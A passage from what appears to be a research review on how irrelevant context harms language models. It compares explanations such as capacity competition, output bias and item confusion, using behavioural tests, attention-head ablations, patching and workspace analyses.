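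If the variables competed for a fixed number of places in memory, the number of correct answers would level off once those places were full. Llama 4 Maverick gave about two correct answers when asked for two, and on average no more than about two when asked for 46. If accuracy falls in a straight line between those results as the logarithm of the number of variables grows, it would be about 50% on ten variables and 30% on 20, or five and six correct answers. A memory with two places could produce the two measured results, but no fixed number of places could produce this rise and fall between them unless overloading the model also damaged answers that it could otherwise give.

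In another experiment, Wang and Sun made the values longer by joining several words into one string, and updated each variable 20 times. Every model's accuracy was below 40% at ten words per value, and nearly every model's was below 5% at 40 words. Because accuracy fell in a similar way with more updates, more variables and longer values, they conclude that all three draw on a single resource.

Similar curves are weak evidence for a shared resource. Suppose a value counts as correct only if every word in it is right, and each word independently has a 91% chance of being right. The model would get 39% of ten-word values right and 2% of 40-word values, even without a shared resource. A better test would vary two kinds of load together, since using more of a shared resource for one should leave less for the other.

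The errors fit item confusion well at first. When there were few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared or gave no value. Item confusion doesn't explain the invented values, which capacity competition does predict. But with 46 variables and 400 updates each, the stream has 18,400 updates, so a length effect is also likely.

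Accuracy declined gradually when the updates came in random order, but when they came in a fixed order, it stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. The abrupt drop looks more like a hard limit than the gradual decline does. But below the threshold, the models handled the same number of old values that had lowered their accuracy in the random version, so much of the gradual decline probably came from difficulty identifying the latest value.

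Wang and Sun also tried to reduce these errors. Telling models to forget a variable's earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates per variable, and the errors then clustered on values that appeared just before the instruction. A fake exchange near the end of the stream worked much better. In it, a user asked for the current values, an assistant gave made-up answers, and the user announced a new set of updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per variable as it normally did at 30 to 45.

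The fake exchange left all the old values in the prompt and added more text. Because of causal masking, it couldn't change how the model had processed the updates before it, only how the model selected among the values afterwards. Much of the original loss must therefore have arisen during selection, which favours item confusion over the idea that reading the old values had already used up some resource. The values may still have competed for attention weight during selection, but that is hard to distinguish from item confusion.

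### Pairings recalled after filler

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* describes a simpler memory test in which no values change. Each prompt lists entities, each paired with a single-token task. Up to 256 tokens of unrelated filler may follow before the model is asked for one entity's task. The answer is correct if the right task has the highest logit among 25 candidates, so random guessing would score 4%.

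The researchers gave 12 models, each with at most 3 billion parameters, lists of up to 64 pairings. They summarised each model's results by a midpoint, the number of pairings at which recall has fallen halfway from its single-pairing level to chance. Without filler, 11 of the 12 models recalled a single pairing at least 91% of the time. The 256 tokens of filler reduced this recall by about 14% in the median model, by 2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and by more than half in Pythia-410M.

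Because of that loss, the estimate of remaining capacity depends heavily on the baseline. It is 53.5% relative to single-pairing recall without filler, and 96.3% relative to single-pairing recall with filler. By the first measure, 10 of 11 models declined, and by the second, only 5 of 9 did.

A simple case shows how both figures can be right. Let $r(K)$ be the recall of one pairing from a list of $K$, after subtracting chance and dividing by single-pairing recall. Suppose that

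$$r(K) = K^{-1/2}$$

Recall then falls to one half at $K = 4$. Now suppose that filler makes every recall 20% less likely to succeed, however long the list is. Measured against recall without filler, the midpoint is where

$$0.8\,K^{-1/2} = 0.5$$

which gives $K = 2.56$. The model appears to have lost 36% of its capacity. But measured against its own single-pairing recall with filler, which is now 0.8, recall still falls by half at $K = 4$. The shape of the curve has not changed.

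The apparent loss can be even larger for a better model. If recall falls more slowly with list length, as $K^{-1/4}$, the midpoint without filler is 16. The same 20% reduction in recall lowers the midpoint to about 6.6, an apparent loss of 59%. Two models may therefore differ in apparent capacity loss only because their recall falls at different rates as the list grows.

If filler took up places the pairings needed, it should do proportionally more damage to long lists than to a single pairing. The figure of 96.3% is evidence against this in the typical model, but it comes from only nine small models, and two curves with the same midpoint can differ elsewhere. The researchers suggest a stricter test, multiplying the curve without filler by the loss for a single pairing and checking whether the result matches the recall measured with filler at every list length.

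Filler did reduce recall a lot in absolute terms. In a separate test with eight pairings and eight models, median recall fell from 54% without filler to 20% with 256 tokens of it. Choosing at random among the eight tasks in the prompt would give 12.5%, so some models were hardly using the pairings. Models with good recall without filler were not consistently less affected by it. Since the filler was unrelated text and set no task, a length effect could explain these losses. Length could also confound tests that vary the number of pairings, because each extra pairing adds tokens.

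### Lost storage or failed access

A model might fail to recall a pairing because it no longer holds the information, or because it holds the information but can't retrieve it. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* includes a short proof that recall alone cannot distinguish these failures. Let $s$ be the probability that the model retains a pairing, $a$ the probability that it retrieves a retained pairing, and $b$ the probability of a correct guess when either step fails. Recall is then

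$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a$$

Recall depends on $s$ and $a$ only through their product $sa$. With $b = 0.04$ and recall of 52%, the product is 0.5, so the model may have lost half the pairings and retrieved the rest, or kept all of them and retrieved half. The same ambiguity exists at every list length and with any amount of filler, so even a complete set of recall curves fits both explanations.

Filler that comes after the pairings, however, cannot change how the model encodes them, because causal masking prevents earlier positions from attending to later ones. The damage must therefore arise when later positions retrieve the information. This argument does not apply to longer lists, because the model can attend to earlier pairings while it encodes later ones.

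The researchers also tested one version of the idea that longer lists crowd the residual stream. If entities with similar vectors interfered with each other, overlap between the vectors should help predict which recalls fail. In seven models, overlap added almost nothing to predictions based on the pairing's position in the list. When a model gave the wrong task, it gave the task of the entity with the most similar vector in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. However, the researchers measured the vectors at the entities' names, which come before the tasks, so crowding could still occur at the tasks or where the model answers.

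### Counting alongside a second task

Memory tests like these give a model more to remember but not a second task. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan used counting as the main task. The model sees a string such as "a, a, a" and has to say how many items it contains. None of the items records the total, so the model can't look up the answer. Dai and Fan define counting capacity as the length beyond which a model no longer gets most of the counts exactly right. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

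They added a second task to the prompts of two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The second task came before the string, and the model had to answer it before giving the count. In one such task, the model followed a chain of words that pointed to one another until it reached a number. In others, it applied a rule to a row or grid of digits, such as replacing every instance of one digit with another, and reported how many times a given digit appeared in the result. The researchers set the difficulty of the row and grid tasks to about 60% of the most the model could handle when given only that task.

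There were two controls. One was a grid whose answer was already printed in the prompt. The other was an encyclopedia-like passage followed by a multiple-choice question about a fact in it. The researchers measured counting capacity five times in each condition. The table shows the averages, with the share of the capacity for counting alone in brackets:

| Before the string | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
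|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 357 | 95 |
| Grid with its answer printed | 324 (0.91) | 88 (0.93) |
| Passage with a question | 367 (1.03) | 85 (0.90) |
| Chain of words | 332 (0.93) | 63 (0.67) |
| Rule on a row | 387 (1.08) | 87 (0.92) |
| Rule on a grid | 291 (0.81) | 84 (0.89) |

The clearest effect was on Claude Sonnet 5, which lost a third of its counting capacity when it also had to follow the chain, even though it followed the chain correctly every time. Both controls also added text and made the model write a number before the count, so length and a bias toward numbers in the prompt are both unlikely causes. Dai and Fan had originally included the chain as a control, because a model can write down its position in a chain but can't tie a note to a particular place in a string of identical items. Without the counting task, Claude Sonnet 5 could follow chains of about 300 links.

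However, a shrinking resource doesn't seem to explain this result well. With the chain, all five measurements were between 62 and 64, while the five for counting alone ranged from 91 to 100. The same model also dropped to 63 in one of the five runs with the reading passage, and to 64 in a separate run with no second task. The chain may therefore reliably trigger a failure that sometimes happens without it, perhaps because the model switches to a less dependable way of counting.

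The evidence from the grid rule in Gemini 3.7 Flash is weaker. Capacity averaged 291 with the grid rule and 357 for counting alone, where individual measurements ranged from 290 to 394. A difference in averages that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But with three second tasks and two models, the chance of at least one such result is about 17% even if none of the tasks has any effect. The grid rule was also not reliably worse than the printed grid, which lowered capacity to 324.

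That variation had already produced a false result. In a first round, with one measurement per condition, the row rule seemed to cut counting capacity by 36% in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 28% in Claude Sonnet 5. Over five measurements, Gemini's average capacity was 8% higher with the row rule than without it, and Claude's was in line with the controls.

A trade-off may also appear in the second task's answers. With the grid rule, Claude Sonnet 5 counted about as well as it did with the controls, but it got only 65% of the grids right, although it could handle grids well above that size alone. The model may have prioritised the count. If the two tasks were competing for capacity, though, larger grids should have lowered accuracy on at least one of them. In the single measurements, accuracy on the grids stayed between 66% and 68% as their size doubled, and counting did not get worse either. The researchers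 did not ask the model to favour one task and then the other, so there is no trade-off curve to show whether the tasks were competing.

Dai and Fan conclude that their results are consistent with a shared resource but don't distinguish it from other ways in which two tasks can interfere. They also tried the experiment on three open-weight models, where it failed as a test because the models solved at most 7% of the row and grid problems. In Qwen3.6-35B, however, even the controls cut counting capacity to between 52% and 56% of its normal level, although the model answered them correctly. Extra text could therefore reduce that model's counting capacity by almost half, even without a difficult task.

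### Arithmetic in the middle of a sentence

A control that uses different text can never match a second task exactly. Emura and Sugawara (2026) avoided this problem in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* by keeping the text the same and changing only the model's task. They placed sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". In one condition, the model ignored the sums and answered a question about the sentence. In the dual task, it solved the sums before answering the question. A third condition had no sums.

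Some sentences were plausible, such as "The bartender blended the cocktail," and others were implausible, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender." The model then answered a question like "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" Earlier research had found that people under mental load rely more on what usually happens and less on grammar, so they are more likely to misread implausible sentences. The researchers expected the same of models that were short of capacity.

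Three of the seven models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, had a larger gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them, although o3-mini and o4-mini still answered almost every question correctly. In the other four, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the sums generally did about as much harm when the model could ignore them as when it had to solve them, so the jumbled text was enough to explain the loss.

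The result for the first three models is some of the best evidence that a task can do harm beyond the text it adds to the prompt. It doesn't quite isolate competition for capacity, because a model that solves the sums also writes out their answers before it reaches the question. This puts more text between the sentence and the model's answer to the question, and sonnets and countdowns did similar damage in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. The three models made the most errors with 30-digit sums, which are more demanding but also take the most text to answer.

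A larger gap also doesn't prove that the models relied more on plausibility, because the same loss in log-odds lowers accuracy more on the implausible sentences, as it does on harder questions in general. A loss of 2 would lower accuracy from 99% to 93% on plausible sentences but from 95% to 72% on implausible ones.

The types of error are more informative. The three models often failed on sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which suggests a plausible event if the reader skips the small grammatical words. GPT-4o also often misread passive sentences, such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail." The models seem to fall back on an easier way of reading, which would be a bias caused by a lost ability. But they also tended to answer "yes", which is the wrong answer to "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?", so a model could make this error without misreading the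 sentence.

A small group of people did the same tasks with one-digit sums. Among the 14 whose results the researchers kept, accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 95% without sums to 82% in the dual task, and accuracy on implausible ones fell from 92% to 75%, so most of the loss was common to both kinds.

For both people and models, Emura and Sugawara discarded every trial with a wrong answer to the arithmetic. This ensures that the remaining trials involved both tasks, but it hides any trade-off in which the arithmetic suffered. If a model sometimes understood the sentence but did worse on the sums as a result, leaving out those trials makes the harm to comprehension look larger than it was. Keeping all the trials would show whether doing well on one task meant doing worse on the other. Asking for the answer about the sentence before the answers to the sums would remove the extra text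 that the model writes between the prompt and its answer about the sentence, while keeping the prompt and both tasks nearly the same.

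## Measurements and interventions inside the model

A wrong answer alone rarely shows whether a model computed the right answer but output another, or never computed it at all. With an open-weight model, researchers can examine the computation between prompt and answer. They can measure how much each attention head adds to the logit of a given word, switch a head off, or stop it from attending to part of the prompt. They can also replace a vector in one run with the matching vector from another, which is called patching. If output bias is the whole explanation, some heads should add support for words in the prompt, and removing that support should restore the lost accuracy. If the model is short of internal capacity, support for the right answer should itself weaken.

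### Heads that copy

Induction heads are the best-understood source of copying. They continue a pattern that has already occurred in the prompt, even a meaningless one. If the prompt contains "Category 40 ids node struction" and later "Category 40 ids node", the model predicts "struction" next. In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that this takes a pair of heads. A head in the earlier layer records at each position which token came just before. A head in the later layer attends to a position where the preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. Researchers have since identified induction heads in models as large as Llama-3-8B.

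Copying does harm when the pattern is wrong. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gave models examples with correct or incorrect labels and decoded the answers that intermediate layers would have given. In early layers, both kinds of example led to similar answers. Beyond a certain layer, the answers given after incorrect examples became steadily less accurate. The paper identified a possible cause, which it called false induction heads. These are attention heads in late layers that attend to false information in the examples and copy it. Removing them reduced the damage. The output bias explanation predicts that later layers will override better answers from earlier ones, as they did here. But incorrect labels, unlike an irrelevant passage, are also evidence about what the user wants.

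### Switching off contextual entrainment

A single sentence of context can cause contextual entrainment, even without a repeated pattern. Niu and colleagues put one sentence before an unfinished statement of fact and measured how the logits changed for the right answer and for the word that completed the added sentence. False sentences had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" would raise the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" would raise the logit of "Asia". Entrainment therefore depends partly on meaning, although it also occurs with random words.

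To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on/off switch and used gradient descent to set the switches. The procedure rewarded a larger lead for the right answer over the shown one, and penalised every head it turned off. For questions about capital cities, it turned off 36 heads. These are the averages on facts that the procedure had not seen:

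| | Logit of right answer | Logit of shown answer | Lead of right answer | Average rank of shown answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,757 |
| Added sentence | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 38 |
| Added sentence, 36 heads off | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,290 |

The added sentence raised the logit of the wrong answer it contained by 4.24. Turning the heads off removed all of that rise and changed the right answer's logit by only 0.53. This is the pattern output bias would produce. But the right answer was the most likely word in every condition, so there was no lost accuracy to restore.

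The procedure chose different heads for other kinds of fact, between 30 and 110 of them. Turning off the 36 heads for capital cities lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most about 3 percentage points, when an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top three words.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whether switching off such heads restores accuracy. They put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in, and measured how much more likely the model became to repeat the whole sentence. Across 26 models, sentences in the prompt became more likely as responses. In six of the models, the researchers then searched for the heads responsible, separately for each of 16 kinds of fact. They also made a shared set from heads that the search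 had turned off for at least eight of the 16, which came to 2% to 4% of all heads. The table gives averages for the six models:

| Heads switched off | Rise in log-probability per token of the shown sentence | Accuracy without the sentence | Accuracy with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared set | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Separate set for each kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

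Switching off the separate sets of heads removed entrainment almost completely, but it also damaged the model, lowering accuracy on questions with no added sentence by 6.8 points. From that lower baseline, the added sentence reduced accuracy by 8.6 points, compared with 16.8 before, so about half of its effect was gone. Accuracy with the sentence rose by only 1.4 points, which would mean entrainment caused less than a tenth of the loss if the damage to the model were ignored.

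The base version of Gemma-2-9B also distorts the averages. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 7.8% when the sentence was present, and switching off either set of heads recovered no more than 2 points. Without that model, the average loss is about 9.5 points, and switching off the shared set recovers a little over 4 of them. Entrainment therefore probably accounts for part of the lost accuracy, perhaps as much as half.

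### Lost support for the right answer

Entrainment explains how a word in the prompt gains support, but not how the right answer loses it. Kukreja and colleagues investigated the loss in five open-weight models. They divide contexts into five classes, and their running example shows how differently these affect the logit of "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is":

| Class | Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
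|---|---|---|
| Golden | A statement that Berlin is Germany's capital | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual | A false statement that Munich is Germany's capital | −2.6 |
| Related | A statement that Paris is France's capital | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful" | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | A longer sentence about computers and simulations | −2.3 |
| Random | The single word "Calculator" | −0.2 |

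Because a raw logit can fall without the answer becoming less likely, the right answer's lead over its strongest rival is a better measure. These are the average changes over many facts, after a short irrelevant sentence and after an irrelevant paragraph of about 100 tokens:

| Model | Logit, short sentence | Lead, short sentence | Logit, paragraph | Lead, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
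| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

After a short sentence, the right answer's logit fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but its strongest rival's fell nearly as much, so more than 80% of the drop did not affect the right answer's lead. In Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer's logit rose. The paragraph did more harm, shrinking the lead in all five models and cutting the odds of the right answer against its strongest rival to between 28% and 48% of their original value. The strongest rival may sometimes have been a word from the paragraph, in which case output bias would explain part of this loss.

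Irrelevant context seems to leave the model's knowledge of the subject intact. When a model processes "Germany", its MLP layers add associated information at that position, and Kukreja and colleagues found this information effectively unchanged when an irrelevant sentence came first. They also put distractors after the question, where causal masking prevents them from changing the question's vectors, and the right answer's logit fell by about as much as when they came before it. The drop must therefore arise mainly at the final position, where the model combines the information.

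The researchers also identified attention heads in the middle layers that find answers stated in the prompt and ignore irrelevant text fairly well. These heads gave unrelated filler only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer stated in the expected form.

To find heads involved in the loss, Kukreja and colleagues scored each head by multiplying its attention from the final position to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct support for the right answer. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads, and most of these are in the last third of the layers. Because the score selects heads whose support for the right answer dropped, that drop is not itself a finding. Any pattern in the heads' support for words in the irrelevant text is a finding, since the score doesn't measure that support.

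A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so the researchers could split it exactly into two parts:

$$o = P + U$$

Here $P$ comes from the prefix, which is the irrelevant text before the question, and $U$ comes from everything else, mainly the question. Intrusion heads added more support for the words of an irrelevant sentence when it was in the prompt. $P$ supplied between 32% (Mistral-7B) and 94% (Qwen2.5-7B) of this increase but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The right answer lost support because $U$ contributed less to it.

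Promoting "Computers" therefore doesn't itself lower the score for "Berlin". The heads that promote "Computers" also pass on less of the question's contribution to "Berlin", but they do this through a different part of their output. Output bias explains the promotion of "Computers", while the weaker contribution from the question is closer to what capacity competition predicts.

### How much attention the prefix takes

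Attention is the obvious resource for the two parts to compete over, since each head's attention weights sum to one. With a short irrelevant sentence in the prompt, the share of attention that intrusion heads gave the prefix ranged from 9% in Llama-3.1-8B to 25% in GPT-2 XL.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, nearly all of that attention came from the marker that opens every text. Nothing comes before this marker, so its vectors are the same in every prompt and hold no information about the question. Taking attention from it should therefore do little harm to the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL, the words that state the relation, such as "capital", lost about 9 percentage points of attention. This is a local form of competition for capacity, because those words are part of the question.

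Blocking a head's view of the prefix tests how much this matters. Let $a$ be the share of the head's attention that goes to the prefix. Blocking the prefix takes its terms out of the softmax sum, which leaves $1-a$ of the original total, so every other weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. The head's output becomes

$$o_{\text{masked}} = \frac{U}{1-a}$$

If the prefix had 20% of the attention, masking it makes the rest of the output 1.25 times as large. If it had half, the rest doubles. The mask therefore both removes the support for words in the prefix and strengthens the contribution from the question, so an improvement could come from either change.

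The mask is a good test of direct competition for attention. If the prefix only took attention from the other positions and left their scores and vectors unchanged, masking it would remove its terms from the softmax sum, and the head would produce exactly the same output as in a prompt with no prefix. Any loss that remains after masking must therefore have another cause.

By this test, attention taken at the final position explains little of the loss in the newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a short sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, and blocking the prefix for 17 intrusion heads raised it by only 0.05. In GPT-2 XL, blocking it for the same number of heads recovered 0.15 of a 0.38 loss. The researchers also blocked the prefix for all heads in the middle third of the layers, which raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17 in any model. Replacing those heads' outputs with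 those from a prompt without the prefix recovered 41% to 90% of the loss in every model except Qwen2.5-7B. These heads' support for the right answer had fallen mainly because the vectors they read or compared had changed, rather than because the prefix was taking their attention.

Kukreja and colleagues also separated the two effects of the mask by making each change on its own. The table shows how the log-probability of the right answer changed after an irrelevant paragraph:

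| Model | Remove the prefix part | Strengthen the rest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.022 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.016 | +0.029 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.064 | +0.035 | −0.016 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.051 | +0.013 | +0.064 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.156 | +0.139 | +0.277 |

In GPT-2 XL, the two changes together made the right answer 32% more likely, and each contributed about half of that improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mask made the right answer about 2% less likely. The explanation that heads divide their attention between prefix and question best fits GPT-2 XL, the oldest model.

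### Filler and the number of heads

The comparison with neutral filler of the same length is the most serious problem for a capacity explanation. Irrelevant text still promoted its own words more than filler did. But in most conditions, filler weakened the intrusion heads' support for the right answer about as much as irrelevant text did. Irrelevant text clearly weakened it more only for long paragraphs in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL. A length effect would produce similar drops, and so might moving the question away from the start of the text.

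Kukreja and colleagues found about the same damage wherever they put the distractor, and they conclude that the damage depends on content. Their result makes position an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show that content matters, because moving the distractor doesn't change its content. The comparison with filler does vary the content, and it provides little evidence that content caused the lost support.

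The researchers also varied the prefix length from 1 to 300 tokens. Support for the right answer fell as the prefix grew to around 50 tokens, then levelled off. If each additional sentence used up more of a limited resource that the answer needed, support should have kept falling.

The uneven distribution of the loss is also hard to reconcile with a single general budget. After a short irrelevant sentence, replacing the outputs of the 20 top-scoring intrusion heads with clean ones restored 93% of the lost logit in GPT-2 XL and 58% in Pythia-6.9B. Replacing the outputs of 20 random heads restored less than 5%. When the search was repeated on five other tasks, at least nine of the top ten heads were the same every time. If all processing drew on one shared budget, the shortage should have appeared in many more heads.

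The loss is less concentrated in the other models. The same replacement recovered only 24% of the loss in Llama-3.1-8B and 18% in Mistral-7B, so about four-fifths of it lay outside those 20 heads. Several smaller shortages in different parts of the model could still produce this pattern.

Intrusion heads are mostly not the heads that cause contextual entrainment. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads were among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. Random selection would give an overlap of 0.7 heads on average and no overlap about half the time, so the two groups appear to be unrelated. Seventeen of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with only three of the 36 entrainment heads. This supports the view that promoting a word shown in the context and losing the right answer are separate processes, although Niu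 and colleagues' set covers only one kind of fact.

### Masking ten heads on longer tasks

Kukreja and colleagues masked a fixed set of about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. They chose these heads once, using simple facts, and left out heads that also retrieve useful information from the prompt. They then tested four models on arithmetic problems (GSM-DC and GSM-IC), questions that require combining two Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA), and medical questions about a research abstract (PubMedQA).

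The mask recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average, ranging from 48.5% on HotpotQA to 63.3% on PubMedQA. The paper's appendix gives 45.3% for PubMedQA, which would lower the average to about 52%. Masking the 20 highest-scoring heads, including those that also retrieve useful information, recovered only 30.5%.

Recovery was uneven. On HotpotQA, the four models averaged 63.5% with only the two useful passages. The table shows what happened when the researchers added irrelevant ones:

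| Added passages | No intervention | Ten heads masked | Clean final vector patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.5% | 42.0% | 59.5% |
| 6 | 25.0% | 50.8% | 56.5% |
| 8 | 20.5% | 48.8% | 56.0% |

The mask recovered almost none of the lost performance with four added passages, but two-thirds of it with six. The masked models also did better with six passages than with four. Neither a gradual shortage of capacity nor a simple output bias would explain why the mask worked only on the longer prompts.

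The mask probably also works differently on HotpotQA than on simple facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking ten heads changed the right answer's logit by no more than 0.015 when the model recalled facts after irrelevant text, but raised HotpotQA accuracy by 29 points with eight added passages. Those passages resemble the useful ones and make the prompt much longer, so blocking them could reduce item confusion or a length effect. The result shows that much of the lost accuracy can be recovered without retraining, but it doesn't identify the cause of the loss.

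Using the mask also requires specifying which part of the prompt the heads should not attend to. When helpful and irrelevant sentences appeared together, masking both made the right answer less likely in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Patching in a clean final state

Patching recovered the most accuracy. At each output step, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the residual stream vector at the final position with the vector from the same problem without distractors. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average, so the damage appears to be almost entirely in one vector.

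However, the researchers applied the patch with only two layers left to run in each of the four models. By then, the next word is mostly determined, and the clean vector may already contain the answer. If so, the patch is much like copying the answer from the other run. It would work whether the cause was output bias, capacity competition, item confusion or length, because it replaces whatever any of them had done to that vector.

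The answer in the clean vector can't fully explain the patch's effect, because some models did better with the patch than they did on prompts without a distractor. On GSM-IC, Llama-3.1-70B predicted the first token of the answer correctly for 57.8% of problems without a distractor and 40.8% with one. With the patch, it reached 65.6%. The last layers can still attend to the rest of the prompt, so they may have combined the clean vector with something useful there, though nobody has shown what that is.

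Replacing outputs at different depths gives a better idea of where the loss arises. In the first third of the model, replacing all attention and MLP outputs at the final position usually recovered less than a quarter of the lost logit. Doing the same in the middle third recovered 56% to 74% in every model except Qwen2.5-7B, and in the last third it recovered 69% or more. The outputs of the last third may also contain the clean answer, so the result for the middle third is more informative. It locates much of the loss where the model is still computing its answer, not just in a final preference among words.

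### A workspace with limited room

If distractors do use up a scarce resource in those middle layers, that resource could be the representations described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information in the human brain becomes available for reporting and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity. Most of the paper's experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

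The researchers read the workspace with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens gives a direction in the residual stream that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Comparing a vector with these directions gives a list of words the model is ready to produce. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 70% of the time, which is good evidence that the model uses these representations to reason.

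These directions are also few. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 were active, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the model's vectors. In a more direct test of capacity, the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had read were in the workspace at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. The number stayed level as the list grew, and older words dropped out.

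When all 80 words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them were present in the workspace after the first few, including words the model had not read yet. The researchers attribute this to the model representing the category, which brings in all its members. Word count is therefore a poor measure of how full the workspace is. A long irrelevant passage on one topic might take up less room than a short list of unrelated things.

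New content can displace old content. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals, which had persisted until then, disappeared within a few words. But they were no longer needed, so losing them did no harm. The information may still have been available, because attention can retrieve it from the earlier positions where the words appeared.

Another experiment found competition between two readings of a single word. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's vector followed the blend fairly smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it moved sharply to one country or the other. This resembles the sudden entry into the workspace that the theory describes in the brain. However, the two countries were alternatives for the same place in the sentence, while a distractor and a question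 don't exclude each other in this way.

In the closest test of capacity competition, the model had to think about two things while copying an unrelated sentence. It could represent two concepts at the same position, but had difficulty solving a multi-step sum in the workspace while representing another concept. This fits the prediction that competition appears only when the main task is demanding enough. However, the model had instructions to do both, so the other concept was a second task, not a distractor it could ignore.

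The tasks that need the workspace are roughly those that a shortage of it should harm most. The researchers suppressed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the spider question, fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text, and finding an answer stated in a passage. Performance on school arithmetic fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once, presumably because the written steps could substitute for the workspace.

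Distractors could cause the same damage only if they entered the workspace, and the evidence on that is mixed. The model represented listed words there when it was just reading them. But what it represented from a passage also depended on the question. In one passage that led up to an adjective, the word "adjective" appeared in the workspace only when the question asked for the part of speech, not when it asked for the next word. A concept was more likely to appear when the prompt told the model to ignore it than when the prompt gave no instruction about it. A passage that a model correctly treats as irrelevant might take up very little of the workspace, while a warning about it might take up more.

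None of these experiments showed a distractor displacing something the task needed. The list experiments showed words being displaced, but no task depended on those words. Performance did suffer in the suppression experiments, where the researchers, rather than a distractor, removed the contents of the workspace. To connect the two results, someone would have to add an irrelevant passage to a question like the one about the spider and find that "spider" disappears from the workspace on the trials the model gets wrong.

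## Whether the limit is fixed: model size, training and extra tokens that help

Capacity competition requires the scarce resource to have a fixed size. But a limit can be "fixed" in three senses, and different evidence counts against each:

| Sense of "fixed" | Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the architecture | No training could remove the loss from a network with this many layers, heads and dimensions | The same network, after different training, avoids the loss |
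| Set by the trained weights | The limit comes from what the model learned, so further training could move it | Training on such prompts leaves the loss unchanged, while a larger network avoids it |
| Constant across prompts | One trained model has the same amount of the resource in every prompt | The model does better on the same question when the prompt gets longer without giving any new information |

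A limit that comes from the weights can still vary between prompts, because training may have made the model better at using some prompts than others.

### Larger models

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured contextual entrainment in two older model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. As Niu and colleagues had done, they recorded how much a short added text raised the logit of a wrong word in it. For each kind of text, they fitted a power law

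$$E(N) = a N^b$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the rise in the logit. A positive $b$ means that entrainment grows with size. The table gives the exponents for both families, and the other figures for the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million and 13 billion parameters:

| Added text | $b$, Cerebras-GPT | $b$, Pythia | Rise in wrong word's logit, smallest → largest | Right answer's lead over that word, smallest → largest |
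|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | −0.33 | −0.26 | 9.69 → 2.30 | −5.53 → 1.03 |
| Related true statement | −0.14 | −0.09 | 7.06 → 3.90 | −4.09 → 4.37 |
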